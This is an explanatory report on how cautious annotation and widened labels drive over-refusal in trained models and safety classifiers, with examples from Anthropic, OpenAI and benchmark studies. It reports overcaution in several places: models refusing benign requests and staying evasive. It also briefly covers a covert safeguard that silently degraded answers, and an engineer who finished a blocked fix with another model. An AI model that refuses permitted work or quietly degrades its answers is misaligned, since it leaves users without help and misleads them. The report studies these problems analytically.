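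The developer then trains the language model itself. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training for the score alone can produce nonsense that the reward model rates highly, so the program also penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. The strength of this penalty is β, and when β is small, training depends mostly on the scores.

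### How a 70 percent preference can become a 99.6 percent refusal rate

Suppose annotators compare an answer with a refusal for many borderline requests and prefer the refusal in 70 percent of the pairs. The reward model fits these choices best when σ(r_refuse − r_answer) = 0.7, so refusals score higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

If the final stage of training reaches its theoretical optimum, the probability of each answer is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by exp(r/β). This multiplies the odds of a refusal by exp(0.85/β), or about 4,800 when β = 0.1. A model that refused 5 percent of these requests before this stage (odds of 5 to 95) would refuse 99.6 percent after it (odds of about 252 to 1).

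| Pairs in which annotators prefer the refusal | Refusal rate after training, β = 1 | Refusal rate after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 55% | 6% | 28% |
| 60% | 7% | 75% |
| 70% | 11% | 99.6% |

With the smaller penalty, the model refuses three-quarters of the time when 60 percent of annotators prefer refusal. Training also amplifies a majority for answering, so when 60 percent prefer that, the model almost never refuses.

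Real training usually stops before the optimum, so these figures show the direction of the effect better than its size. The effect also depends on which requests the reward model distinguishes. Suppose the 70 percent averages two rates, with annotators preferring refusal in 90 percent of pairs about poisons and 50 percent of pairs about cleaning products. A reward model that separates the two topics would push refusals to nearly 100 percent for poisons and leave them at 5 percent for cleaning products. A reward model that groups both under "dangerous chemicals" would learn the average, and the language model would refuse 99.6 percent of both.

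Annotators' initial preference for refusal can come from being penalized more for missing a threat than for raising a false alarm, which also makes them quicker to label something a threat. The stored choice doesn't show how unsure they were, and the same information is lost when a graded answer scale is collapsed into fewer categories.

### Evasive models and vague instructions

Anthropic ran into this problem in 2022. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers try to provoke a chatbot into bad behaviour and pick the more harmful of its two answers. Training then favoured the other answer. Such comparisons show a model what to avoid, but they contain few good replies to difficult requests, and a bland refusal is rarely the more harmful answer.

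Later that year, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* reported that the earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. The company attributed this to its crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. In the new work, it told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. This explanation is plausible, but it is the developer's own. On this account, the design of the task was enough to make the assistant evasive, even if nobody feared a lawsuit.

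In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that when instructions leave too much open, annotators fill the gaps with their own views, and the model may become overly cautious or judgmental. For example, when annotators ranked answers to people who mentioned self-harm, some favoured answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not help someone in another country.

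OpenAI addressed this by breaking the desired behaviour into small statements about an answer, such as "contains an apology" or "is judgmental". The method uses a language model to check which statements are true, then adds a weighted sum of the results to the ordinary reward. It scored 97.1 out of 100 on a combined measure of how well a model avoids unsafe answers and needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback. Written rules also make the boundary easier to inspect and change.

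### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's earlier safety training taught models to decide whether a request was harmful and then either comply or refuse. In August 2025, with GPT-5, OpenAI switched to "safe completions", a method that judges the answer instead of the request. Training penalises unsafe content in the answer, more heavily if it is more serious, and otherwise rewards helpfulness. OpenAI reported that this made answers both safer and more helpful when a request could have legitimate or harmful uses.

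With safe completions, the positive class contains answers instead of requests. If a user asks about cleaning products, the label depends on whether the answer gives dangerous instructions. The class can still widen to cover harmless answers, but the user may then lose a paragraph instead of the whole answer.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes how Claude should behave, also states that failing to help usually has a downside, even if it is sometimes justified. It suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message. Claude should decline some requests even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to cause grave harm, and can grant others even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small. The cost-ratio threshold therefore varies by kind of request.

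### How testers measure over-refusal

Over-refusal is a model's refusal of a request that its developer's policy allows. XSTest, a benchmark by Röttger and colleagues, measures it with safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, uses harmless requests in ten sensitive categories. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses both benchmarks. A language model classifies each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the share of responses in the two refusal categories. Indirect refusals are included because a model can avoid a question without saying no.

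A model can achieve a low refusal rate by answering everything, so testers also need requests that it should refuse. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on questions from biological research, includes 15 such requests. Each has an explicitly harmful aim, has no defensive or medical purpose, and is specific enough for independent reviewers to agree that a model should refuse it. The expected refusal rate on these requests is at least 95 percent.

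Safer models also tend to refuse more harmless requests. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety and over-refusal across 32 leading models. We would expect this if models differed mainly in their threshold for refusing, and less in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

More recent figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested both versions and three other models on harmful and benign requests in seven languages. It sent the requests either through the developer API with no standing instructions or with the instructions used on the claude.ai website.

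| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests, API | Benign requests refused, API | Harmless responses to harmful requests, claude.ai | Benign requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 95.86% | 0.01% | – | – |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 98.51% | 0.49% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 0.03% | – | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 0.35% | 98.79% | 0.49% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71% | 0.40% | 98.29% | 0.91% |

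In the API columns, the safer models also refuse more benign requests, although some neighbouring scores are too close to rank with confidence. Per 1,000 requests of each kind, the website's instructions prevented about 16 harmful responses from Fable 5 and added about 5 needless refusals. If benign requests on sensitive subjects outnumber harmful ones by more than about three to one, the instructions add more needless refusals than the number of harmful responses they prevent.

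The trade-off isn't fixed, since on claude.ai Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.8 on both measures. Anthropic reports that Opus 5, a later model, kept a high rate of harmless responses and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. It also reports that, on security-related requests in its coding tool, Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

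These benchmarks cover only requests that are clearly safe. *Blind Refusal* studies requests for help getting around rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. These requests involve breaking a rule, so standard tests don't count a refusal as a mistake. Whether the refusal is a mistake depends on what the developer's policy was meant to allow.

### The classifiers launched with Claude Fable 5

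Fable 5's over-refusal rates of 0.01 and 0.49 percent would surprise many of its first users. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. If a classifier detected a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its outputs), the older Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

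Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It was no longer certain this was enough, because the model had become better at real scientific work and well-resourced groups might seek its help. For now, Anthropic would send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. It said it wanted to release Fable quickly and safely, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

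*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes security classifiers that block clearly harmful requests, requests that could serve either attack or defence, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch. It therefore openly chose an operational definition wider than the intended concept. Few organisations that have widened a label have documented their reasons so clearly.

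Anthropic was less open about a fourth safeguard, against using Fable 5 to develop rival frontier models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the safeguard at first made the model's answers worse without telling the user. The company estimated this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Researchers objected to what one critic called "secret sabotage", and within days Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible.

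That correction probably widened the category. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust, whereas an invisible one can be targeted more narrowly and produce very few false positives. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Users are still better off knowing that a different model has answered them, but in this case the transparency may have led to more false positives.

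### What users and testers reported

Complaints began almost at once. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a customer who said nearly all his Claude Code sessions switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn, including one where he had typed only "hello!". Another user couldn't get help editing a résumé for an application security architect job. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics.

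People who get a normal answer don't file bug reports, so these complaints can't show how common the problem was. The word "hello!" may not have been the trigger, because the checks cover everything the model reads, including its memory of earlier conversations and content from connected apps, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The customer said no files or project content were present, so the cause is unclear.

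Independent testers provide better evidence because they chose their questions before knowing which ones the classifiers would block. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collects their results. Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8 percent of its tasks, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, the fallback rate was about 35 percent. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

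Vals AI also scored Fable 5 in two ways, first with Opus 4.8 answering the questions that Fable's safety classifiers blocked, then with each block counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the first method gave 93.18 percent and the second 55.56 percent. The difference is the share of questions that were blocked and that Opus answered correctly, so the classifiers must have blocked more than a third of the test. On Vals AI's overall index, the score fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent.

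### What "less than 5 percent of sessions" leaves out

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5 percent of sessions. This can be true even if some users can hardly use the model. Suppose that 3 sessions in every 100 involve biology or computer security, and the classifiers fire in all of them, as well as by mistake in 1 of the other 97. The average is 4 percent, but biologists and security engineers get the older model whenever they ask about their field.

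The figure also includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false-positive rate. If 1 session in 100,000 is a serious attempt at misuse and the classifiers fire in 4 percent of sessions, at most 1 block in 4,000 stops such an attempt. That precision would be lower than that of Amazon's scan for abuse images, although a false alarm here leads to an answer from a slightly weaker model rather than a report to the authorities.

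The low over-refusal rates in the system card are probably consistent with this. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its classifiers and model switching turned on. If a classifier sent a harmless virology question to Opus 4.8 and Opus answered it, the test would presumably have recorded an answer. The test questions also came from 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy, which may not include much ordinary laboratory work. *RefusalBench*, by contrast, counts a block by a provider's filter as a refusal. An auditor comparing models would need to know which method each developer used, and should ideally report reroutes separately.

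### From a wider category in June to a narrower one in September

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers about a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says the behaviour in the report involved only routine defensive security work, which less capable models could also do.

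Before Fable 5 returned on July 1, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier to block that behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This is good evidence that outside pressure widened a category, because the timing fits and Anthropic itself links the pressure to the change. The pressure can't explain why the safeguards were already so broad at launch.

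Anthropic narrowed the biology category in August. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's rules to specify which benign uses to exclude, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data developed from the revised rules. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks to an Opus model fell by about 85 percent. Users could again ask about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback.

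Labeling examples according to written rules has an advantage over training on a log of past removals, as a moderation platform might. A company can correct an overly broad boundary by changing the rules and producing new examples, without having to find every old mistake.

In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and relaxed its security safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60 percent fewer false positives in one place and around 60 percent fewer interventions per Claude Code session in another, but not every intervention is a false positive. The company had also decided to let users search for software vulnerabilities, though not develop ways to exploit them. Blocking such a search was correct under the old rule, so allowing it reduces interventions without making the classifier more accurate.

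Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times, 40 times because someone was looking for vulnerabilities and 60 times by mistake. Allowing vulnerability searches removes the first 40, and better detection removes 20 of the mistakes. Interventions fall by 60 percent, but mistakes by only a third. Anthropic hasn't published the real split, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from the rule change.

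Anthropic still keeps strong security and biology safeguards on Fable and offers Mythos to approved organisations through expanded verification programmes, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

### Pressures on both sides

A developer has several reasons to fear a miss more than a false alarm. The June suspension cost Anthropic nearly three weeks of sales of its best generally available model. Developers also face lawsuits. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. A student who can't get an answer about cell biology has no comparable claim. A single attack carried out with a chatbot's help would also get far more attention than thousands of needless refusals.

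But chatbot users notice false alarms and can easily leave, unlike people whom a benefits agency wrongly flags. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Axios presents the September changes as part of an effort to keep customers when people expected Anthropic to file for a stock-market listing and OpenAI had a rival model on the way.

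Competition may therefore have helped narrow the category, but the timing doesn't prove it. Anthropic had promised at launch to reduce false positives, and better classifiers take time to build even if nobody complains. The safeguards it loosened most affected ordinary health questions and everyday programming, which involve many customers. It kept the restrictions on virology and drug design, where there are fewer users and more danger, so commercial and safety reasons would lead to much the same pattern.

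Billing creates another small difference. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology, distillation or AI-development classifiers block before the model has written anything. It doesn't charge for requests blocked at that stage in other categories, including cybersecurity. The company says it charges because doing so disrupts coordinated attacks and because false positives are rarest in the categories where it charges. Even so, Anthropic loses a sale when it wrongly blocks a security engineer's request at that stage, but may still charge a biologist for a wrongly blocked request.

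### When one miss could be catastrophic

The best argument for defining "harmful" broadly is that some mistakes can't be undone. Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't get elsewhere. Such a person would try to disguise the work as ordinary research, and legitimate research can look dangerous. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. If a classifier can't distinguish a dangerous request from a harmless one, it can't block the first without also blocking the second.

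Suppose a fallback costs the user the equivalent of $1 in quality, and a successful misuse would cost the world $1 billion. Rerouting a request is then worthwhile if its chance of enabling that misuse is above about one in a billion. A biology question with a 1 in 100 million chance has an expected cost of $10, so the developer should reroute it, even though it is almost certainly harmless.

The result depends heavily on the cost of a false alarm. Anthropic believes that AI's greatest opportunity to do good is in biology and medicine. If one blocked request in a million would have led to a treatment worth $100 million, each block costs another $100 on average. That raises the threshold to about one in 10 million, so the developer should now let the same question through. Nobody knows the true figures, and a company is likely to count the harm from a disaster it could be blamed for more carefully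 than the harm from a delayed treatment.

When a classifier misses a harmful request, only the additional harm should count against it. If Opus 4.8 or a freely available model would have given an attacker the same help, blocking Fable 5 prevents no harm. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer makes this objection from experience. Claude Code found a security flaw in his own product, and a safeguard then blocked work on the fix. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, and argues that criminals can do the same. This is only one case, and he doesn't say which Claude model he was using, but it shows that a false alarm can itself reduce security. His argument is weaker for biology if, as Anthropic says, Fable 5 can give help that isn't available elsewhere.

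Anthropic also compared releasing Fable 5 with a broad biology category to waiting for a more precise classifier. Waiting would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including programmers and lawyers who never ask about viruses. Releasing it and sending biologists to an older model leaves few people worse off than not releasing it. This argument supports a broad category as a temporary measure, and weakens the longer the category stays broad.

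Verification programmes allow different thresholds for different people. If 1 biology request in 100 million from the general public is dangerous, but only 1 in 10 billion from vetted laboratories, the same weighing of missed dangers against wrongful refusals can justify blocking the first group and serving the second. But vetting also burdens users. The engineer behind ./techtipsy objected to sending in an identity document, giving up data-retention exemptions and waiting several business days for an answer that might be no, just to repair his own software.

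## What a model learns from widened labels, and why ordinary tests miss it

Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its training examples for biology, but many developers can't do the same because they inherit their labels from moderators, investigators or police officers. A model trained on such labels learns to predict what those people would have recorded, including their habitual mistakes.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give a formula for what such a model learns about a case of kind *x*:

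P(labelled positive | x) = (1 − β(x)) × P(positive | x) + α(x) × P(negative | x)

P(positive | x) is the chance that a case of this kind meets the written definition, and P(negative | x) is the chance that it doesn't. Annotators miss a positive case of this kind with probability β(x) and mark a negative one as positive with probability α(x). The first term therefore covers the real positives that annotators catch, and the second covers their false alarms.

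Suppose 2 percent of comments that look like football banter are real threats, and annotators label 90 percent of the real threats and 60 percent of the harmless ones as threats. The share of these comments labeled as threats is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.98, or about 0.61. A well-trained model gives such comments a score of about 0.61, which matches how often annotators label them as threats but is about 30 times the share that are real threats.

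### Why random errors do less damage

If annotators instead mislabel a random 10 percent of all comments, they mark about 100 of 1,000 harmless recipes as threats and leave 900 unmarked, so most of the labels are still correct. The model gives recipes a score of 0.10, and it gives a comment with a 90 percent chance of being a threat a score of 0.82. These scores are closer to 0.5 than they would be with perfect labels, but a threshold of 0.5 still leads to the same decisions.

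Menon and colleagues prove that the 0.5 threshold remains correct even if annotators make more mistakes on some kinds of case than on others. The proof requires that, for each kind, annotators are equally likely to err in either direction and are wrong less than half the time. Widened labels break the first condition because the errors mostly go one way.

Random errors can still do harm at low thresholds. In this example even a recipe scores 0.10, so an operator who flags everything at or above 0.10 would flag every comment. Organisations that set low thresholds to avoid misses therefore have more reason to worry about careless labelling.

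Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared the two kinds of error. They trained a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions about short messages, such as which department should handle a request. They replaced some of the 2,818 training labels with wrong ones but left the labels of 1,065 test items unchanged. In the patterned version, each wrong label was the option that earlier models had most easily confused with the right one, so login questions were labelled as password questions.

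| Wrong labels in the training data | Accuracy on the unchanged test labels |
|---|---|
| None | 86.9% |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% |
| 20%, patterned | 79.4% |

Patterned errors in 20 percent of the labels did nearly as much damage as random errors in 40 percent. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because Khan and Misri trained only one model for each error condition, and a language model wrote all the messages. They also used the test items to choose the confusable options, which may exaggerate the gap between patterned and random errors. On the other hand, most of the labels on football banter are wrong, a higher error rate than the 20 percent in the patterned version.

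A low overall error rate can be misleading. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates a drug study in which annotators record patients' side effects, and the drug's true effect is 1.0 on the scale used. Labels from an annotator who makes random errors give an estimate of 0.62. Labels from a second annotator, who is more accurate overall but misses side effects specifically among patients taking the drug, give 0.37. Missing these cases narrows the category and makes the drug look safer than it is.

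Collecting more labels from the same annotators averages out their random mistakes, but it only gives the model more examples of any mistake they make consistently. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that reward models are likely to learn errors that push annotators' choices in one direction, and that the later stage of training can then amplify those errors.

### A perfect score for the wrong concept

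Suppose 300 of 10,000 comments are threats under the written definition. Annotators mark 290 of them, along with 485 harmless comments (5 percent of the other 9,700), for a total of 775 positives. If the 485 are all football banter, a model can learn to copy the labels perfectly.

Developers usually set aside part of a labelled collection as a test set, so the test labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels. The table compares a model that copies these mistakes with one that follows the written definition exactly.

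| | Model that copies the labels | Model that follows the written definition |
|---|---|---|
| Comments flagged | 775 | 300 |
| Precision on the widened test labels | 100% | 97% |
| Recall on the widened test labels | 100% | 37% |
| Precision against the written definition | 37% | 100% |
| Recall against the written definition | 97% | 100% |

The copying model gets a perfect score, although 63 percent of the comments it flags are harmless. The model that makes no mistakes appears to miss almost two-thirds of the threats, so a developer who compared the two on this test would discard the accurate model, and a larger test set would only make the developer more confident in that wrong choice.

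Careless labelling is easier to notice than consistent widening. If the 485 mistakes were scattered at random, no model could predict them, and even the best one would get a poor score, which might prompt someone to check the labels. When annotators widen a category consistently, a model can learn their mistakes, and a test labelled the same way won't reveal them. Balagopalan and colleagues had to test models trained on feature labels against people's direct judgements of the rule to see that the models flagged too much.

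The same problem affects research on label errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) explains that researchers can add artificial errors to clean data, as Khan and Misri did, but these may not resemble real errors. If researchers instead use data with real errors, they usually have to measure accuracy against labels that are also wrong.

Developers who rely on test scores can also choose the wrong inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) compares models used to choose patients for extra care. The models were trained to predict medical spending, a proxy label for medical need. One used 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details, and a simpler one used 128 inputs about current health. The simpler model identified more of the patients who had at least three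 chronic diseases a year later, regardless of how many places the programme had.

The richer model should predict spending at least as well, so an ordinary test would rank it higher. But some of its extra inputs are more closely associated with who gets expensive care than with who is ill. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, removing an input improves predictions of the true outcome if the input is associated with the proxy label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. If the labels contain only independent random errors, the usual advice to include more information holds.

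A test score is also specific to one policy. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, had people label the same 62 pairs of images under five policies. The share labelled unsafe ranged from zero under the most permissive policy to 59 percent under the strictest, which bans pictures of a kiss. Existing filters that did well under their training policy did much worse under others. A filter trained on the strictest policy could therefore score highly on its own test and still work poorly for a company that allows pictures of a kiss.

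Developers sometimes reread the cases on which a model and a test disagree. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) introduces a filter for chatbot requests and tests it on seven public benchmarks. After examining the filter's failures, its developers concluded that most of the harmful requests it seemed to miss were mislabelled in the benchmarks. They may be right, but they were judging their own product. Developers who reread only the disagreements will also miss harmless requests that are labelled harmful in the benchmark and flagged by the filter, which are the errors that widened labels produce.

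### How caution gets counted twice

Suppose posts of a certain kind have a 6 percent chance of breaking a platform's rules. Cautious annotators mark them as violations 15 percent of the time, so the model gives them a score of 0.15. The platform's operator also wants to be careful and flags anything that scores at least 0.10. That threshold is right if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. So the operator flags these posts, although their true chance of breaking the rules, 6 percent, is below the threshold.

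The effect can be much larger than it looks. If annotators catch every real violation (β = 0), the formula gives an α of about 9.6 percent. If they are equally cautious about other posts, a score of 0.10 corresponds to a true chance of only about 0.5 percent. An operator who flags posts at that score is then acting as if a miss were about 200 times as bad as a false alarm. To flag only posts with a true chance of at least 10 percent, the operator would have to raise the threshold to about 0.19.

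Developers can also build caution into training by giving mistakes on positive examples more weight. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares this with training a model to estimate plain probabilities and choosing a cautious threshold afterwards. If a developer gives positive examples nine times the weight, the model's estimated odds of a positive rise ninefold. A threshold of 0.10 by itself treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, so if the operator applies that threshold to the weighted model, the system treats a miss as 81 times as bad.

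Gans shows that, under certain conditions, choosing the threshold after training is at least as good for any decision as training the model to be cautious. Training for caution can blur the difference between likely and unlikely cases, and no later threshold can restore it. He allows an exception for users who can't reliably apply a threshold themselves. A weight of nine is at least written in the code, so a developer can undo it more easily than they can undo annotators' caution.

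*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) shows that keeping an old threshold after scores have risen can lead to more wrongful rejections. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.23 for a model that predicted whether actions were hazardous. They then trained the model further on comparisons, using the same formula as reward models. This inflated its hazard estimates, and at the old threshold the rate of wrongly rejected cases rose from 1.7 percent to about 13 percent. Raising the threshold to between 0.42 and 0.46 removed the resulting loss in performance.

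The training formula inflated the scores here, but an operator would face the same problem if cautious annotators had inflated them. The researchers could correct the threshold because they had other cases with known outcomes. An operator who uses the widened labels to choose a new threshold will only match the annotators' caution more closely.

### Cases that nobody checks

A model's flags can affect which labels exist for training the next model. Researchers call labels selective when an earlier decision determines whether anyone learns the truth about a case. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the formal statement of the problem in machine learning to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Medical researchers described a closely related problem, "verification bias", in 1983. Doctors give the definitive test only to some patients, so nobody knows how many of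 the others are ill.

Suppose a benefits agency serves two neighbourhoods of 1,000 recipients each, and 10 percent of the files in each contain an error. Its model flags more files in the first neighbourhood, so staff check 500 files there and find 50 errors, but check only 50 in the second and find 5. If a developer treats every unchecked file as correct, the recorded error rates are 5 percent and 0.5 percent. The next model will rate people in the first neighbourhood as ten times as likely to have an error, staff will check even more of their files, and the new results will seem to confirm the difference.

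Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this process with one police officer and two areas. Each day the officer is more likely to visit the area with more recorded crime, and any crime found there adds to that area's record. If the chance of finding a crime on a visit is 10 percent in one area and 11 percent in the other, the officer eventually visits only the second.

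They also ran simulations based on two areas of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 recorded incidents. Estimates of drug use justified sending 56.7 percent of patrols to the first area, but the simulation moved towards sending all of them there. Including crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it.

Ensign and colleagues found a simple correction, in which the system discards a larger share of the crimes found in areas that officers were more likely to visit. In the simulations, patrols then moved towards the right shares. But this corrects only for where the police look. If officers also began to record loitering as drug crime, the corrected system would still learn the wider category. The researchers acknowledge that their solution may fail if recorded crime doesn't follow true crime.

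What happens after a flag determines which mistakes stay hidden. When a benefits agency investigates the people it flags, it can discover false alarms but not the fraud it missed. The reverse is true of bail, because detaining everyone with a high score hides the false alarms. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that tests have the same gap, because their data come from the decision system that a new model is supposed to improve.

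Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case that are scarce in it. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail for selective labels, even when the data include everything that influenced the earlier decisions. One difficulty is that if nobody ever checked a certain kind of case, there are no labeled examples of it to give more weight to. They propose using experts' decisions to fill some of the gaps where the experts decide consistently. This could help if the experts are right, but if they all treat banter as a threat, it would add more training labels with the same mistake.

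### When the true labels can't be recovered

A developer who knows how often annotators err can work backwards from the labels to the truth. Menon and colleagues rearrange the formula to give

P(positive | x) = (P(labelled positive | x) − α(x)) / (1 − α(x) − β(x)).

For football banter, this is (0.606 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6 − 0.1), or 2 percent, which is the right answer. But a small error in α can change the result a lot. If the developer estimates α at 59 percent instead of 60, the result rises to about 5 percent. If annotators mark all banter as threats, α is 1 and β is 0, so the denominator is zero. Every piece of banter then has the same label, so the real threats can't be identified from the labels.

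The developer usually doesn't know α and β. The labels on banter would look the same if 61 percent of it were truly threatening and annotators never made a mistake. More labels of the same kind can't distinguish these two explanations. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) shows that the problem exists even in a simpler setting, where the chance of error depends only on whether a case is truly positive.

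*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) calculates the minimum error this uncertainty causes. Suppose that for 5 percent of cases, the label annotators usually give is wrong. In the worst case, any method that learns only from these labels will have an error rate at least 2.5 percentage points higher than the best possible classifier's, however much data it gets. Guessing at random on the affected cases would get half of them right, but the method can't identify those cases.

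They also prove that the simplest approach, training on the labels as if they were all correct, does nearly as well as any other method in the worst case. This helps a developer whose annotators are usually right about every kind of case, but if the labels have been widened, a cleverer training method is unlikely to substitute for better labels.

Some methods go further by adding assumptions. *MIND* (2026) assumes that the errors follow a limited number of patterns and tries to learn them. *InstanT* (2023) proves that error rates for individual cases can be worked out from three labels per case, provided the labels are independent and informative. A platform could easily pay three people to label each comment, but if all three learned from the same training slides that banter counts as a threat, their errors wouldn't be independent, and the method would treat their agreement as evidence that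 the label is correct.

The missing information has to come from outside the existing labels. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a smaller group when collecting it for everyone would cost too much. Even if that group is too small to train a model, its data can show which of two existing models better predicts what the organisation wants to know.

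## How to audit the labels for a boundary that has moved

An auditor can learn a lot about a labelling standard before testing the trained model. The easiest checks use documents the organisation already has, so they come first. Suppose a platform's annotators marked 2.8 percent of comments as threats last year and 6.2 percent this year, and an auditor wants to know why.

### Compare the guideline versions

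The auditor starts by collecting every version of the labelling guidelines, along with training slides and messages in which supervisors answered annotators' questions. From these, the auditor lists each type of case that someone added, removed, merged or reworded. An invented list might look like this:

| Date | Change to the threat guidelines | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Adds wishes of harm, such as "I hope you crash" | New policy, announced to users |
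| 14 March | "Intends harm" becomes "may intend harm" | None |
| 2 May | Merges "threat" with "intimidation" | Simpler screen for annotators |

The February change openly revised the written definition. The March change deserves more attention because one added word lowered the threshold for a positive label and nobody recorded why.

*PrionNER* (2026), which introduces a set of labelled medical texts on prion diseases, includes a real list of this kind. Annotators did not initially label "died" and "death" as complications, but they did under the final guidelines. The names of certain types of MRI scan moved from the label "imaging test" to "imaging sequence". The first change enlarged the "complication" category, while the second only moved cases between categories. An auditor needs to record where new cases came from, because a category such as "threat" can grow by absorbing comments that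 annotators used to label as harassment. *PrionNER* could not formally compare its two annotators' training labels, because it had kept only the merged version. Organisations that want to audit their labels later should keep each annotator's original answers.

The standard that annotators apply can change even when the written guidelines don't. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), an interview study, one participant said that instructions were incomplete or altered by the time they reached annotators. Another said that teams labelling their own data might not document the work properly. The auditor therefore has to look at what annotators do as well as at the guidelines.

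### Relabel anchor items blind

For this check, the auditor needs a set of old comments, called anchors, with their original labels and the context that annotators saw at the time. Current annotators relabel the anchors, which are mixed in with their ordinary work. They shouldn't see the old labels or know which comments are anchors.

Suppose the auditor draws 500 anchors at random from comments that users reported last year.

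| | Positive now | Negative now |
|---|---|---|
| Positive last year | 92 | 8 |
| Negative last year | 38 | 362 |

Annotators changed 46 labels. If they were only being inconsistent, about half of the changes should go each way. McNemar's test measures how lopsided the changes are:

(38 − 8)² / (38 + 8) = 900/46 ≈ 19.6.

If the standard had not changed, a test statistic above 3.84 would occur about 5 percent of the time, and one as large as 19.6 about once in 100,000. Positives rose from 100 to 130, an increase of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval roughly 3.4 to 8.6). The auditor can then read the 38 new positives. If 30 of them are football banter, that points to a particular rule or training example.

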